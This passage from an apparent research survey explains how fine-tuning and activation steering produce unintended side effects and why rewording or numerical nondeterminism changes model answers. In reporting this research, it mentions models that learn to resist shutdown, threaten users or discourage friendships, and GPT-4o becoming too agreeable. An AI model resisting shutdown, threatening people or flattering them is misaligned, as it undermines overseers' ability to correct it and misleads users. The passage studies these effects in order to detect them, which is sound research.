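These experiments probably exaggerate the strength of such links in ordinary models, because few real characters appear in 1,000 documents that all pair the same two traits. They also don't show which explanation of emergent misalignment is correct, since a model could learn the pairing as an ordinary association. But they show that testing a model before a correction may not help find the correction's side effects. The friendship-discouraging behavior never appeared until the harmless-looking fine-tuning brought it out. Hahm and colleagues could prevent this by first training the model against the hidden behavior, but only because they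 knew what it was.

### Predicting side effects by reading the data

Jin and Ren forecast which examples a model will forget, and Sheng and Lu try to predict flips, but both start with questions that someone already has. To foresee that lessons in business will lead a model to lie, a developer first has to work out what to ask about, perhaps by reading the training data.

Ye and colleagues tested how well people and models can predict such side effects. They collected 6,575 small datasets, many of which look like ordinary post-training data. The side effects of training on them fall into eight categories, which include resisting shutdown, threatening the user, acting distressed and responding as if it were the nineteenth century. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model fine-tuned on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

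A dataset qualified if training on it made Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, show the behavior more often than sampling error in the original rate would explain. The increases were often modest, but 72% of the datasets also had a significant effect on all five other models that Ye and colleagues tried, including one about eight times larger. The side effects therefore depend largely on the data, so it is reasonable to try to predict them from the data. However, only 53% of the datasets whose effects were hardest to guess affected all five models.

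In the main test, machine learning researchers read datasets and chose which of the eight behaviors each one would cause. The 21 of 25 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions on 64 datasets. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 then did the same task. The results depend heavily on what counts as a correct prediction.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 |
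|---|---|---|---|
| Only the behavior the dataset was selected for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any of the eight behaviors that the dataset induces | 50% | 63% | 86% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter rule, but after the study they found that many datasets induced several behaviors at once, so someone could name a real side effect and still be marked wrong. They switched to the more generous rule, under which about four of the eight answers are right for an average dataset.

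The generous rule has a weakness, though, because 67% of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Someone who always answered "resisting shutdown", without reading anything, would have been right about two times in three, slightly more often than the researchers were. When GPT-5.6 missed the behavior that a dataset had been selected for, it usually gave that same answer, which accounted for most of the 29-point gap between its two scores. The 57% is therefore better evidence than the 86% that it can predict side effects.

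It is also unclear how much of this resistance to shutdown is new. Ye and colleagues believe that the original model often answered such questions with disclaimers or stock refusals, and that almost any fine-tuning on their data made it more willing to engage. Some answers may therefore count as resistance mainly because the model no longer deflects the question.

Under either rule, GPT-5.6 did much better than the researchers, who spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each dataset. The exact percentages mean less, because Ye and colleagues chose the datasets to range from easy to hard for GPT-5.6 models. Larger models didn't always predict better.

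Some of the side effects also disappeared when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again. Fine-tuning is partly random, as the Amazon team's retrained copies of BERT showed. If researchers select datasets because one training run showed an effect, they will include some whose effect was due to chance. No one can reliably predict those effects from the data, so even an ideal forecaster would score below 100%.

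Choosing from eight behaviors is also easier than predicting side effects without a list, as a developer must. Ye and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 suggest four possible side effects for each dataset in its own words. A judge model found that at least one of the four matched for 81% of the datasets. That is useful if each suggestion is easy to test, but most of the suggestions could still be false alarms. Each dataset also had only about 150 examples, all artificial, whereas real post-training data is far larger and more varied.

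### Predicting side effects from internal vectors

Another approach uses the model's own reaction to the data. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, run the original model on the training examples and record the vector it computes at the last token of each one. (Mengru Wang led this work; the Wang of *REPAIR* is someone else.) They average these vectors, then ask the model test questions while adding the average to its internal vectors:

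new vector = old vector + strength × average vector of the data

If the model's answers shift, the method predicts that training on the data will shift them in the same direction. The method does not change the weights, and a forecast took between about a tenth and a quarter of the computing time of training.

Wang and colleagues tried this on data that looked harmless but changed the model's favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

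| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method did well for pandas and the United Kingdom. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but missed most of the change. For New York, it predicted an increase, but the city almost disappeared from the answers. Training on ordinary data had nearly the same effect on New York, reducing it to 0.8%, so the drop probably came from fine-tuning in general and not from this dataset in particular. Two simpler methods, searching the data for keywords and asking GPT-4o to read it, failed to detect any of the biases.

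Even the good forecasts somewhat overstate how well the method predicts, because Wang and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone forecasting before training would not know which strength to choose, and the choice greatly affects the forecast. With the average taken from four examples, the forecast for Reagan fell from 17.6% at a strength of 2 to zero at a strength of 3, because pushing the vectors too far makes the model produce nonsense.

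When Wang and colleagues measured unsafe answers, the method also predicted the direction of the change better than its size. Four datasets each raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75%, and the method predicted an increase each time. But it predicted the largest increase, to 52.1%, for a set of ordinary instructions that raised the rate only to 44.85%. The largest actual increase, to 47.85%, came from secure code, so a developer using these predictions to decide which dataset needed the closest inspection would have picked the wrong one.

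Developers can also change a model's behavior on purpose by adding a vector to its internal vectors during use, a method called activation steering. To make a model more concise, for example, a developer subtracts its internal vectors on prompts that suppress concision from those on prompts that express it, then adds the difference whenever the model runs. Because the developer can switch steering on and off without retraining, its side effects are much easier to measure than those of fine-tuning.

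Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured side effects for 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. In each model, they steered the 47 to 52 behaviors they could reliably control, each at five strengths on up to 96 prompts. A separate model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors. For each pair of behaviors, they calculated how much the score for one changed as they increased the steering of the other.

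Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect, so steering one behavior typically affected 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths. Adding random vectors changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, so the effects probably did not come from disturbing the model in general.

A single pattern, ranging from elaborate answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in these side effects. For instance, steering that made a model show more initiative also tended to make it explain more and be less concise. Jin and Ren had found a similarly simple structure in forgetting. But when Ong and colleagues removed the main pattern, about half of the significant side effects of steering remained largely unchanged, and the effects on safety behaviors differed between model families.

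Developers often compare two steering vectors to judge whether steering with one will affect the behavior the other targets. Ong and colleagues found that this works poorly. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. One reason is that similarity gives the same forecast in both directions, but side effects can differ by direction. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this, so the forecast for each of those pairs was wrong in at least one direction.

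Their own method predicts side effects without steering the model. It uses the model's ordinary runs to estimate how a change to the vectors in one layer shows up a few layers later, and which features of the later vectors go with each behavior. Together, these estimates predict whether steering will strengthen or weaken a behavior. The predicted direction was right for 68% to 78% of the side effects the method flagged as large.

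Ong and colleagues found that the size of a side effect depended mainly on which behavior was affected, not on which behavior they steered. Some behaviors change easily, just as some of Jin and Ren's documents were easy to forget. A developer could list the most easily disturbed behaviors and check them after every change. It is much less certain that the directional forecasts would work for retraining. Steering adds one known vector at one layer, while fine-tuning can change weights throughout the model in ways nobody knows in advance.

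### Looking for side effects after the change

When forecasts fail, developers can compare the model before and after a change. Most such tests measure something the tester chose beforehand, as OpenAI's did. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) instead use a language model to look for differences and then test whether they are real.

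Both versions of the model write free-form answers to the same prompts, which are grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes in a sentence how the versions differ. Another model then scores how well each of a set of new answers on the same topic fits that description, without being told which version wrote it. If the scores separate the two versions by more than chance would explain, the difference counts as confirmed. Because the method tests many descriptions at once, it uses a statistical correction meant to keep false discoveries to about 5% of the confirmed differences.

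To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. The method identified the persona in every run, even though they searched only answers on topics unrelated to that persona. This is a fairly easy test, because a prompted persona can affect nearly every answer, while the side effects of a correction may be slight.

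They then applied it to models that developers might really produce. One comparison involved a model with edited facts, and another involved a version of Llama 3.1 trained on a large collection of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much broader change. The table gives the average number of confirmed differences.

| Prompts | Differences proposed | Confirmed after editing facts | Confirmed after training on reasoning |
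|---|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and opinions | 135 | 41 | 108 |
| Prompts likely to draw out stereotypes | 50 | 37 | 25 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions | 15 | 13 | 13 |

On the second set of prompts, editing facts produced more confirmed differences than the broad retraining did, even though editing is supposed to leave everything else unchanged. The edited model's answers changed in ways another model could describe and recognise. This agrees with the earlier evidence that edits can pass the standard tests while damaging other abilities.

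Several descriptions may refer to the same change, so the counts do not give the number of separate side effects. They also varied between runs; the count of 41 varied by about 12. The differences after editing were subtle. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the confirmed differences scored an average of 0.63 on the first set of prompts and 0.71 on the other two, so someone shown a single answer often couldn't tell which version had written it.

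A confirmed difference may also be harmless or an improvement, so a person still has to judge whether it matters. With GPT-4o, a description such as "agrees with the user more readily" might have given the testers who felt something was off a measurable reason to delay the release. But the method can find only differences that its prompts bring out. If nobody includes a prompt about friendship, an audit of the rubber-duck model will find only a playful way of explaining science.

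## Why a reworded question can get a different answer

A reworded question can get a different answer even if the model's weights stay the same, so wording matters as well as subject when testers choose prompts.

### From different words to different logits

Different words give the model different tokens. From these it computes different internal vectors in every layer, and so arrives at different logits.

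Pre-training does little to make a model answer two wordings of a question the same way, because no term in its loss compares the two answers. The model learns to treat wordings alike only as far as that helps it predict the training text. This often helps, since phrases like "the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital" appear in similar contexts. But a model can reach a low loss without giving exactly the same probabilities after both phrases.

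A small shift in the logits changes the answer only if the top candidates were already close. Suppose a model is choosing between just two candidates for the capital of Australia, "Canberra" and "Sydney", and Canberra's logit is 0.2 higher. Canberra then has a probability of 55%. If a rewording shifts the gap by 0.5 in Sydney's favour, Sydney leads with 57%, and the answer changes under greedy decoding. If Canberra had started with a lead of 4, the same shift would only have lowered its probability from 98% to 97%.

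Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, tried to explain why rewording shifts the logits as much as it does. They start from an approximate limit on how far two wordings can differ in the log-probability they give to an answer:

difference in log-probability ≤ sensitivity × distance

The distance is how far apart the vectors for the two wordings are in a given layer. The sensitivity is how strongly small changes in that vector can affect the answer's log-probability, measured by the length of the gradient. If a model brought wordings with the same meaning close together, the distance would shrink and the answers would have to agree. ResNet-101, an image classifier, moves pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. But in Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in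 the late ones.

The contrast is unclear because Liu and Chu scaled ResNet's vectors to a length of 1 before comparing them, but evidently not Llama's, which were more than 2 apart, the maximum for vectors of length 1. Some of the growth in the distance between Llama's vectors may only mean that vectors get longer in later layers. A high limit on the difference also doesn't make the difference large. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chu forced the vectors for two wordings to be identical at a chosen layer. This consistently made the model less sensitive to the wording, so the differences between the vectors contribute to the differences in the answers.

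Typing errors moved the vectors furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. A misspelt word often breaks into quite different tokens, while a synonym leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. However, the paraphrases in this comparison replaced at most three words, so a complete rewording might move the vectors more than a typing error. None of the models had more than 4 billion weights.

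Liu and Chu also report that in most models the template around a question, meaning the instructions and layout, accounted for more of the variation in the logits than the question did. This doesn't show that the template has more influence on the answer, because a template that raised every logit equally would account for a lot of variation without changing any answer.

### Facts tied to the text that taught them

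Rewording can cause a much larger shift if the model learned a fact in one form and the question puts it in another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*. They invented 100,000 people, so that they would know exactly what text the model was trained on, and gave each person a six-sentence biography with a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They then trained a small model from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked it about the other half.

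The model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did far better when the training text included several versions of each biography.

| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, in different words but the same order | 41% |
| Five, in the same words but different orders | 70% |
| Five, in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

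To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read each fact from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. In the model that had seen one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer almost every time just before the employer's name, but only 2% of the time at earlier points. The model had linked the employer to all the earlier details together, such as the birth date and university, rather than to the person. A question that contains only the person's name doesn't supply those details. In the model trained on the most varied biographies, the classifiers could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography had stated any of them.

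Birth dates are an exception that fits this explanation well. They always came straight after the name in the single biographies, and the model answered 33% of the questions about them, a much higher share than for most other facts.

More repetition didn't solve the problem. A model with 682 million weights still failed after being trained on every biography 1,350 times. But when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pre-training, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. Commercial models are pre-trained on many questions and answers, and on many wordings of well-known facts, so they should have this problem mainly with obscure facts.

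*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The researchers first gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could supply 95% to 98% of the facts. They then removed the article and asked four questions about each fact, two wordings of a direct question and two of its reverse. When the models had to answer without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer all four questions for 26% to 34% of the facts.

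The failures were more common for obscure subjects. When Gemini 3 Pro had the article's text, it could supply 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages, almost as many as the 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Without the text, it could recall only 63.3% of the obscure facts, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones.

Calderon and colleagues compared performance on questions close to Wikipedia's own wording with performance on freer ones, and found no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons. This is good evidence against a large general advantage for familiar wording, but wording could still matter for individual facts. Because they compared overall performance, if one wording works better for some facts and worse for others, the differences cancel out, as positive and negative flips do in an update. Faghih and colleagues found this pattern in their paraphrase tests.

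### Facts learned in one direction

The order in which a text presents a fact can matter more than its wording. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The training data contained each fact in 30 wordings, but always in the same order. The table shows how often the model then answered new questions correctly.

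| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description, it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Thirty wordings had not helped because none put the description before the name.

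The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they were capable of the logic. The likely cause is next-token prediction, which teaches a model what follows a given text but not what came before it. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, whose training includes filling gaps in a text, scored about 80%. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that more training text doesn't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens. Many will therefore appear in only one order.

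Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. GPT-4 correctly identified 1,573 parents from the celebrity's name. Given the parent's name instead, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the researchers counted it as correct if any of ten attempts was right. GPT-4's training to protect people's privacy may have lowered that figure, but Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

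The gap has since narrowed. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-5 on facts it could supply when given the article's text, and found that without the text it could recall 82.9% in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Letting it reason first reduced the difference from 9 percentage points to 2. The reverse direction was generally no harder on multiple-choice questions, so they conclude that the models have the link in both directions and only fail to retrieve it. But a multiple-choice question supplies the names, so a model could instead start from each name and check whether it leads to the description. Reasoning could help in the same way, by letting the model propose names and test them.

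"Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" and "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" have different answers, so they are not paraphrases. But a paraphrase can cause the same difficulty if it replaces a name with a description. "Where was the first woman in space born?" has the same answer as "Where was Valentina Tereshkova born?", but the model must first recall the name from the description.

### Wording that suggests an answer

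Some rewordings shift the logits because they hint at the answer the person expects. In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes/no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, or by adding milder and stronger phrases that seek agreement. Many models became more likely to answer yes when a question included one of these phrases.

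For example, "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?" could be reworded as "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" If the logit for "No" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "Yes" with the first wording, and adding "isn't it" raises the logit for "Yes" by 0.5, the model will wrongly answer "Yes" to the second.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that post-training on users' ratings can make a model too agreeable. But Takayama and colleagues found signs that some of these tendencies are present after pre-training, and that post-training doesn't fully remove them. This is plausible because, in human writing, a question ending in "isn't it?" is probably followed by agreement more often than a neutral question is.

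The models had particular trouble with antonyms. If "Is a whale heavier than a horse?" becomes "Is a whale lighter than a horse?", the right answer changes from yes to no. A model that leans towards yes when it is unsure will get one of the two wrong, and its answers will be inconsistent because they are the same.

### Changes without any rewording

A model can give different answers to exactly the same question, so a different answer to a reworded question doesn't prove that the new wording caused the difference.

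Identical requests can get different answers, usually because of sampling. If a model gives "Canberra" a 55% probability, two identical requests will get different answers about half the time. At 98%, this happens less than 4% of the time. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) repeated identical multiple-choice questions in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* and found that small models typically answered only 50% to 85% of them consistently. Medium-sized models seemed much more consistent.

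Greedy decoding removes the sampling but not the small rounding differences that batching causes. The order in which numbers are added can change the rounded result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 would come to 1000, because each 4 would be rounded away, but 1000 + (4 + 4) would come to 1010.

Even the same question can get different answers because the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers changes with the batch size, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the hardware busy. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the person asking cannot see or control. The paper rejects the common explanation that the order depends on which of the processor's parallel units finish first, because repeating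 the same calculation on the same batch gives exactly the same result.

To measure the effect, the laboratory sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times under greedy decoding. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After the laboratory changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

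In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 replies from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models.

Two systems may give different answers even if each one is repeatable. Du and colleagues ran the small model TinyLlama in two 16-bit number formats. Repeated runs within each format always matched, but only 41% of the outputs were identical between the formats. As when comparing two versions, a tester comparing wordings has to keep all such settings the same, or repeat each wording often enough to see how much the answers vary by themselves.

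### How an early difference grows

Because each token affects those after it, an early difference can grow in a long answer. Rounding differences are useful for studying this because the question stays exactly the same. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025; also titled *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*) compares two answers to one question at the point where they diverged. In one run, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. In the other, "know" had 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. A change of only about 0.12 in the gap between the two logits was enough to change the word.

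Yuan and colleagues ran four models under greedy decoding with 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The table shows the standard deviations of the results across these combinations on AIME 2024, a set of difficult maths problems. The two DeepSeek models write out long reasoning before they answer.

| Model | Accuracy, 16-bit numbers | Accuracy, 32-bit numbers | Length of answer, 16-bit numbers |
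|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 points | 0 | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 points | 0 | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 points | 0 | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 points | 0 | 119 tokens |

The 16-bit figures are for BF16, a common format that keeps fewer significant digits than the other 16-bit format tested. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three problems. The difference in length is partly because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048. Even so, the results show that a tiny numerical change can change how a long solution proceeds. Rewording the question can do the same, and it affects the logits from the first word of the answer.

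Different reasoning can still lead to the same result. On MATH500, an easier test, the length of the first DeepSeek model's answers also varied by 2,774 tokens, but its accuracy varied by only about 1 point. Long reasoning gives a model more opportunities to diverge, but also more opportunities to correct a mistake or retrieve a fact. This may be why reasoning reduced the gap between directions in GPT-5.

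### When a different answer is right

Two similar questions may ask for different things, so researchers have to check their paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues discarded rewordings that shared too many words with the original. They then used one model to judge whether the questions in each remaining pair asked for exactly the same information, and another to check whether each question implied the other. Human annotators compared about 1,250 of the pairs, with 92% to 98% agreement. Even after these checks, a few pairs may differ in meaning, and a changed answer to one of those could be correct.

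The right answers to two related questions may be the same, opposite or simply different, as these examples show.

| First question | Second question | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra both times |
| Is a whale heavier than a horse? | Is a whale lighter than a horse? | Yes, then no |
| Who is Tom Cruise's mother? | Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son? | Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Tom Cruise |
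| Someone has collapsed on the pavement. What number do I call? | Someone has collapsed on the sidewalk. What number do I call? | Possibly 999, then 911 |

The questions in the last pair differ by only one word, and a dictionary would list the two words as synonyms. But "pavement" suggests the person is in Britain and "sidewalk" that they are in North America, where the emergency number is different. A model that ignored this clue would be more consistent but less helpful. The safest answer to either question would give both numbers and the places where each works.

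The form of the expected answer can also affect a question's meaning. Survey researchers expect the same person to give stable answers to equivalent forms of a question. *Evaluating Response Reliability Under Varying Likert-Scale Formulations in Survey-Style MCQA* applies this standard to models that stand in for human respondents, using 1,235 opinion questions with answer scales that vary in wording, order and, in some cases, number of options. Someone who chooses "agree" from three options might choose "somewhat agree" from five without changing their mind, so a tester must decide which answers on the two scales count as the same.

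Answers can also differ in wording without contradicting each other. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are correct, because Queens is part of New York City, but a word-for-word comparison would count them as different.

Clues about the person asking are harder to judge. A question in technical language may deserve a more detailed answer than the same question from a child, but the two answers should agree on the facts. "Sydney is the capital of Australia, isn't it?" shows what the person believes, so a model might reasonably explain the mistake more fully. But the person's belief isn't evidence about which city is the capital, so the answer should still be Canberra.

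## How often rewording changes the answer

A model's overall score can stay almost the same when a tester rewords every question, even if many individual answers change. Researchers therefore compare the answers question by question, using several measures of consistency.

### Measures of consistency

Suppose a tester asks a model five questions, each in its original wording and in four paraphrases, and gets these results.

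| Question | Original | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Paraphrase 3 | Paraphrase 4 | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | right | wrong | right |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| 5 | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |

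In the formulas below, *n* is the number of questions and *k*ᵢ is the number of wordings of question *i*, counting the original as wording 0. The value of *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | (1/*n*) Σᵢ *c*ᵢ₀ | 60% |
| Average accuracy over all wordings | (1/*n*) Σᵢ (1/*k*ᵢ) Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | 60% |
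| Right on at least one wording | (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | 100% |
| Right on all wordings | (1/*n*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ | 20% |
| Mismatch rate | questions where the original's result differs from the most common result, divided by *n* | 40% |
| Conflict rate | questions with at least two different results, divided by *n* | 80% |

Accuracy on the original wording equals the average, 60%. A majority vote also gives 60%, because question 2 changes from right to wrong and question 3 from wrong to right. Someone who looked only at these scores would conclude that rewording had no effect.

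Some of these measures depend heavily on the number of wordings. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, independently of the others, it will answer all the wordings correctly 77% of the time when there are five, but only 63% when there are nine. This makes results hard to compare across studies that use different numbers of wordings.

### Steady scores and changing answers

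Faghih and colleagues applied these measures to 13 models. Four were OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, and nine were open models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The questions came from two factual tests, SimpleQA (1,129 questions) and TruthfulQA (511), and two maths tests, GSM8K (989) and MATH-500 (152).

GPT-4.1 mini wrote each paraphrase following a randomly chosen instruction, such as to reorder the clauses, use safe synonyms or adopt a formal or casual tone. The paraphrases then had to pass the automatic meaning checks described in the previous section. All the models used greedy decoding.

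Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23.3% and the conflict rate 47.6%. The table shows some of the TruthfulQA results, in percent.

| Model | Original wording | Average | At least one wording | All wordings | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 | 16.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 | 16.4 |
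| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 47.8 | 15.3 | 19.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 16.9 | 18.3 | 37.4 | 7.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 | 13.7 |

Qwen-3 1.7B had the highest mismatch rate on this test, yet its accuracy by majority vote was the same as on the original wording. Its accuracy corresponds to 65 right answers out of 385 in both cases. Under the majority vote, the model missed 22 questions it had originally answered correctly and correctly answered 22 it had originally missed.

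Those 44 questions make up only about half of the 89 mismatches. On the factual tests, an answer could be right, wrong or not attempted, and the other 45 questions changed between wrong and not attempted. Similarly, GPT-4o had a mismatch rate of 19.1% on SimpleQA, but only about 9% of the questions changed between right and not right. A switch between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance matters to the person asking, but neither wording produced a right answer.

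The conflict rates are less certain. The highest is 47.6%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K, but a more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies about 65%. The paper also gives two figures, 70.0% and 87.2%, for the share of GSM8K questions that GPT-4.1 answered correctly in every wording. The corresponding figures for the factual tests are consistent.

Some of the inconsistency in maths may also come from faulty paraphrases. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original wording, while accuracy by majority vote usually changed by less than 2 points. A few paraphrases that altered the problem would produce this pattern, because they would lower the average without changing the majority answer. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic checks on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, the highest share of the four tests.

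To test this, Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved, which raised agreement with the annotators to 97.7%. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0% and GPT-4.1 mini's from 2.7% to 1.4%, while Llama-3-8B's fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases may therefore explain a good part of strong models' small mismatch rates on easy maths, but not the larger rates of weaker models.

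How often rewording changes the answer also depends on how the tester chooses the rewordings. Yu and colleagues used a generator designed to find paraphrases that cause mistakes, and tested each model on five paraphrases of every question. Stronger models generally made fewer errors on a single paraphrase, but they still got at least one of the five wrong for many questions they had answered correctly.

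### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

Faghih and colleagues also tested six sizes of Qwen-3 with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The table shows the mismatch rates in percent.

| Billions of weights | TruthfulQA, direct | TruthfulQA, reasoning | MATH-500, direct | MATH-500, reasoning | SimpleQA, direct | SimpleQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | 28.4 |
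| 1.7 | 23.1 | 17.7 | 11.9 | 1.6 | 21.8 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 19.0 | 10.9 | 7.3 | 3.0 | 20.3 | 18.8 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 16.3 | 20.2 |
| 14 | 11.7 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| 32 | 13.7 | 9.5 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |

Averaged over the four tests, larger models were more consistent, and so were models that reasoned before answering. Reasoning helped most in maths, where a model can work out the same answer from different wordings. But on SimpleQA, reasoning made four of the six models less consistent. None of them answered more than 5% of those questions correctly, so there were few right answers they could reach by reasoning, and most of the changes were between a wrong answer and no answer.

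The comparison is approximate because the two columns for a test cover somewhat different sets of questions. For the largest model on TruthfulQA, the results include 388 questions answered directly but only 275 answered after reasoning.

The smallest model's low mismatch rate on SimpleQA, 9.1%, doesn't show that it is reliable, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Without reasoning, the smallest model declined to answer 90% of the questions and got none of the others right. Llama-3.1-8B had an even lower mismatch rate, 2.6%, because it declined 96% of them.

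### Whether the scoring is to blame

The best-known figure for sensitivity to wording is much larger than any of these. According to Faghih and colleagues, Melanie Sclar and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only details of a prompt's format, such as capitals, spacing and list numbering, could shift accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. This was the largest difference Sclar's team found, not a typical one.

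*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity in such studies comes from the scoring. Many multiple-choice tests count the listed option with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of using its written reply. If a change of format makes the model more likely to begin with "The answer is", the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the first token may be a poor guide to the option it would choose. Other tests search the reply for specific wording and mark a correct answer as wrong if the model phrases it differently.

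Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 prompt templates, which differed in their instructions and in how they labelled the options. They scored the replies in the traditional way and also had another model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, Google's Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template under the traditional scoring. The standard deviation across templates was 28 points under that scoring and 0.5 points when the other model judged the replies.

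Rankings also became more stable. Among the four open models, the correlation between the rankings from any two templates averaged 0.30 with traditional scoring and 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means identical rankings. On a set of maths problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results as stable as the judge's, so the problem is crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

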